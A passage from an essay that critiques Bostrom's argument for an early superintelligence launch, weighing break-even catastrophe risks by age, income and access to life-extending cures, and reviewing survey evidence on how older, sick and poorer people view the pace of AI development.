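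Bostrom's estimate that today's young people will have longer total lives than today's old people is doubtful. At current death rates, an American aged 80 can expect to reach 89, while one aged 20 can expect to reach only 80, because the older person has already survived the risks of earlier ages. Bostrom reverses this ranking by assuming that medicine will keep improving during the decades the young have left. The young would need almost ten extra years to catch up, but they would gain only about eight if life expectancy rose as fast as it did in the United States between 1990 and 2016. Bostrom also leaves such progress out of his main models. Without it, giving priority to people with short total lives favors the young and a later launch of superintelligence.

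The last row shows the view that a life of about seventy years is already complete. Bostrom calls it the "full cup" view, because pouring more into a full cup adds nothing. On this view, a successful launch loses much of its benefit. The young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and people over 70 have little at stake either way. A 20-year-old American has a 79% chance of reaching 70. In Bostrom's example, a successful launch would raise that to 96%, so a launch with more than an 18% chance of killing everyone would make the 20-year-old less likely to live a full life.

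Bostrom replies that this view confuses age with the things that usually come with it, such as pain, loneliness and the loss of independence. If people recovered their health and their friends did too, he sees no reason for their years to lose value after 70. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In the study of hospital patients over 80 mentioned earlier, the people who made decisions for the patients underestimated how much the patients valued their remaining time. A year later, surviving patients were willing to give up even less of that time for better health.

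This is a good answer to anyone who thinks later years are worth little to the person living them, but a weaker one to anyone who thinks it unfair that one person dies at 20 when most others reach 80. Bostrom mentions this "fair innings" view and notes that the fair share of years would presumably rise if people normally lived to 500. But nobody lives to 500 before a launch, and a failed launch would deprive the young of even today's normal lifespan.

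### When only some people get the treatment

The argument from priority also assumes that the worse off would receive the cures. If only 30% of people ever did and the rest still had 40 years left, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 0.3 × 1,400 + 0.7 × 40, or 448 years. The break-even catastrophe probability would then be 1 − 40/448, or about 91%, not far below the 97% with full access.

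Most people would lose life expectancy despite that average. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, the 30% who get the treatment can expect 1,120 years of life instead of 40, while the other 70% can expect 32. Any risk of catastrophe shortens life expectancy for the excluded group, so never launching is at least as good for them as launching on any date.

Giving priority to the worse off now counts against the launch. If doubling anyone's expected lifespan counts as an equal gain, whether from 20 years to 40 or from 700 to 1,400, short lives get much more weight and the break-even risk falls from 91% to 66%. Someone who cared only about the worst-off group would accept no risk. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before any launch, and in this example a majority would have good reason to refuse.

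However, few people could be sure in advance that they would be excluded. Someone with even a 10% chance of getting the treatment could expect 176 years after a successful launch (0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40), so their break-even risk would be 77%. This again depends on the treatment being extraordinarily good. If it gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, a 10% chance of access would justify a risk of only about 5%.

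A milder and more likely case is that poorer people get the treatment, but later. Suppose 30% of people receive it at launch and the other 70% receive it 20 years later. As in the earlier example of a 20-year lag, 61% of the poorer group survive the wait, and people in that group live an average of 865 years after a successful launch. The break-even is 96% for the whole population and 95% for the poorer group alone. Both groups gain, but in the example where the best launch date carries a 32% risk, someone alive at launch has a 68% chance of getting the treatment if they are in the richer group and a 41% chance if they are in the poorer group.

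A longer wait harms older people most. If cures reached rich patients in 10 years and poor patients in 30, the American life table implies that 88% of 60-year-olds in the first group would live to receive them, compared with 29% in the second. Among 20-year-olds, the figures are 99% and 95%. Actual survival rates in poor countries would be lower, but most people there are young, so a majority could still survive a 30-year wait.

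Contrary to Bostrom's conclusion, poorer people may have reason to want a later launch than richer people. Their wait for cures depends more on clinics, health budgets and trained staff, which governments can improve before superintelligence exists. If launching a year earlier brought them cures only six months sooner, their best delay would be about 19 years, compared with about 9 for people who got the treatment at launch.

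### Could the benefits be shared?

Treatments that poorer people can't afford at first may become affordable as prices fall, as HIV drugs did once an Indian company began making copies. By Bostrom's numbers, even a 20-year wait would leave poorer people much better off on average. But some would die before prices fell, and others might still be unable to get treatments that need a modern hospital, even if the drugs were free.

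People who never get a rejuvenation therapy might benefit from superintelligence in other ways, and sooner. Anthropic cites a WHO estimate that 4.5 billion people lack essential health services. Good medical advice by phone could reach many of them long before such a therapy did. For someone with 40 years left, five extra years would justify accepting a catastrophe risk of up to 11%, and a life twice as good would justify up to 50%. Ordinary AI could provide some of these gains without the same risk, so they are only partly a reason to launch superintelligence.

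The strongest reply is that access is a political choice. Governments and AI companies could agree before the launch to license cures cheaply, pay for factories and share early supplies. Gilead set a precedent by licensing generic versions of its HIV-prevention drug early.

The best time for poorer countries to insist on such an agreement is before the launch, when AI companies and rich governments may still want their cooperation. Afterwards, poorer countries might have little to bargain with. A promise may not be enough, since rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines even though they said they supported sharing them. Money set aside in advance and licenses that take effect automatically would be harder to abandon than a promise.

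### What older, sick and poorer people say they want

If people cared only about their own lifespans and expected cures soon, the old, the sick and the poor should be the most eager for fast AI development. Surveys show little sign of this, but most measure attitudes to the pace of AI in general, and none of those described here measures what risk of death people would accept for a longer life.

Few Americans want AI to move faster. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in September 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Older people are the most likely to say it is moving too fast. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 79% of people aged 65 and over said so, compared with 64% of those under 30. In another YouGov poll (2026), which began later that month, 45% of adults under 45 expected AI to improve their own lives, compared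 with 31% of those 45 and over.

Young adults are also wary of AI, so a greater dislike of AI does not fully explain why older people want a slower pace. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, and that views became more negative particularly among young adults. Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026) also found that younger adults were more worried than older people about the next 20 years.

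The most relevant survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), asked 2,000 American adults about AI far beyond human ability. Bryson Gillette conducted it for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so the choice of questions may have favored caution. In the survey, 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop such AI, and 22% called it a bad one. More people, 83%, favored curing diseases as a reason to develop AI at the level of human experts. Unease about more powerful AI may explain some of the difference, but some people may want cures without wanting an end to aging and death.

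In the same survey, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, or that developers should first confirm they can control it and make it safe. People aged 55 and over made up 45% of this group. Another 16% of respondents supported developing it through normal business or as fast as possible, and 39% of those supporters were under 35.

Poorer people didn't seem to want AI developed quickly either. Among households with incomes below $50,000, the most popular policy was slow and heavily regulated development, followed by an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The pause wasn't in the top three for households with incomes above $100,000. Worry about jobs may be part of the reason. In YouGov's early May poll, 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were at least somewhat worried that AI would replace work they relied on, compared with 47% of people with higher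 incomes.

Evidence from poorer countries is thinner. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* quotes an Anthropic researcher who found users in lower- and middle-income countries more optimistic about AI than those in rich ones. She warned that early adopters there may be unusually hopeful. People can also be optimistic about AI without wanting it to arrive sooner.

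None of these surveys reports the views of sick people separately. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a set of interviews with Claude users in 159 countries. Those who hoped AI would transform health care had often lost relatives or lived with chronic illness. A software engineer in Poland whose daughter has a neural disorder hoped faster AI would help find a cure. These interviews show that some families want speed for the reason Bostrom gives, but not how common that wish is among the sick.

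People can strongly want cures and still want caution. In late 2025 Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, and 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, making it the most common choice. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% chose prioritizing safety over growth as one of their top three answers, and 27% chose slowing development.

Bostrom anticipates that people may say they want something other than what would extend their own lives, because they disagree with him about the risk, care about grandchildren or future generations, or misunderstand their own interests. Häggström considers the reply that people are confused about what they really want, and calls it paternalism to impose a large risk of death on them for that reason. Older people could also favor a slower pace without being confused. An 80-year-old who expects cures to take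 20 years has almost no chance of receiving them, and may care more about the grandchildren who would share the risk.
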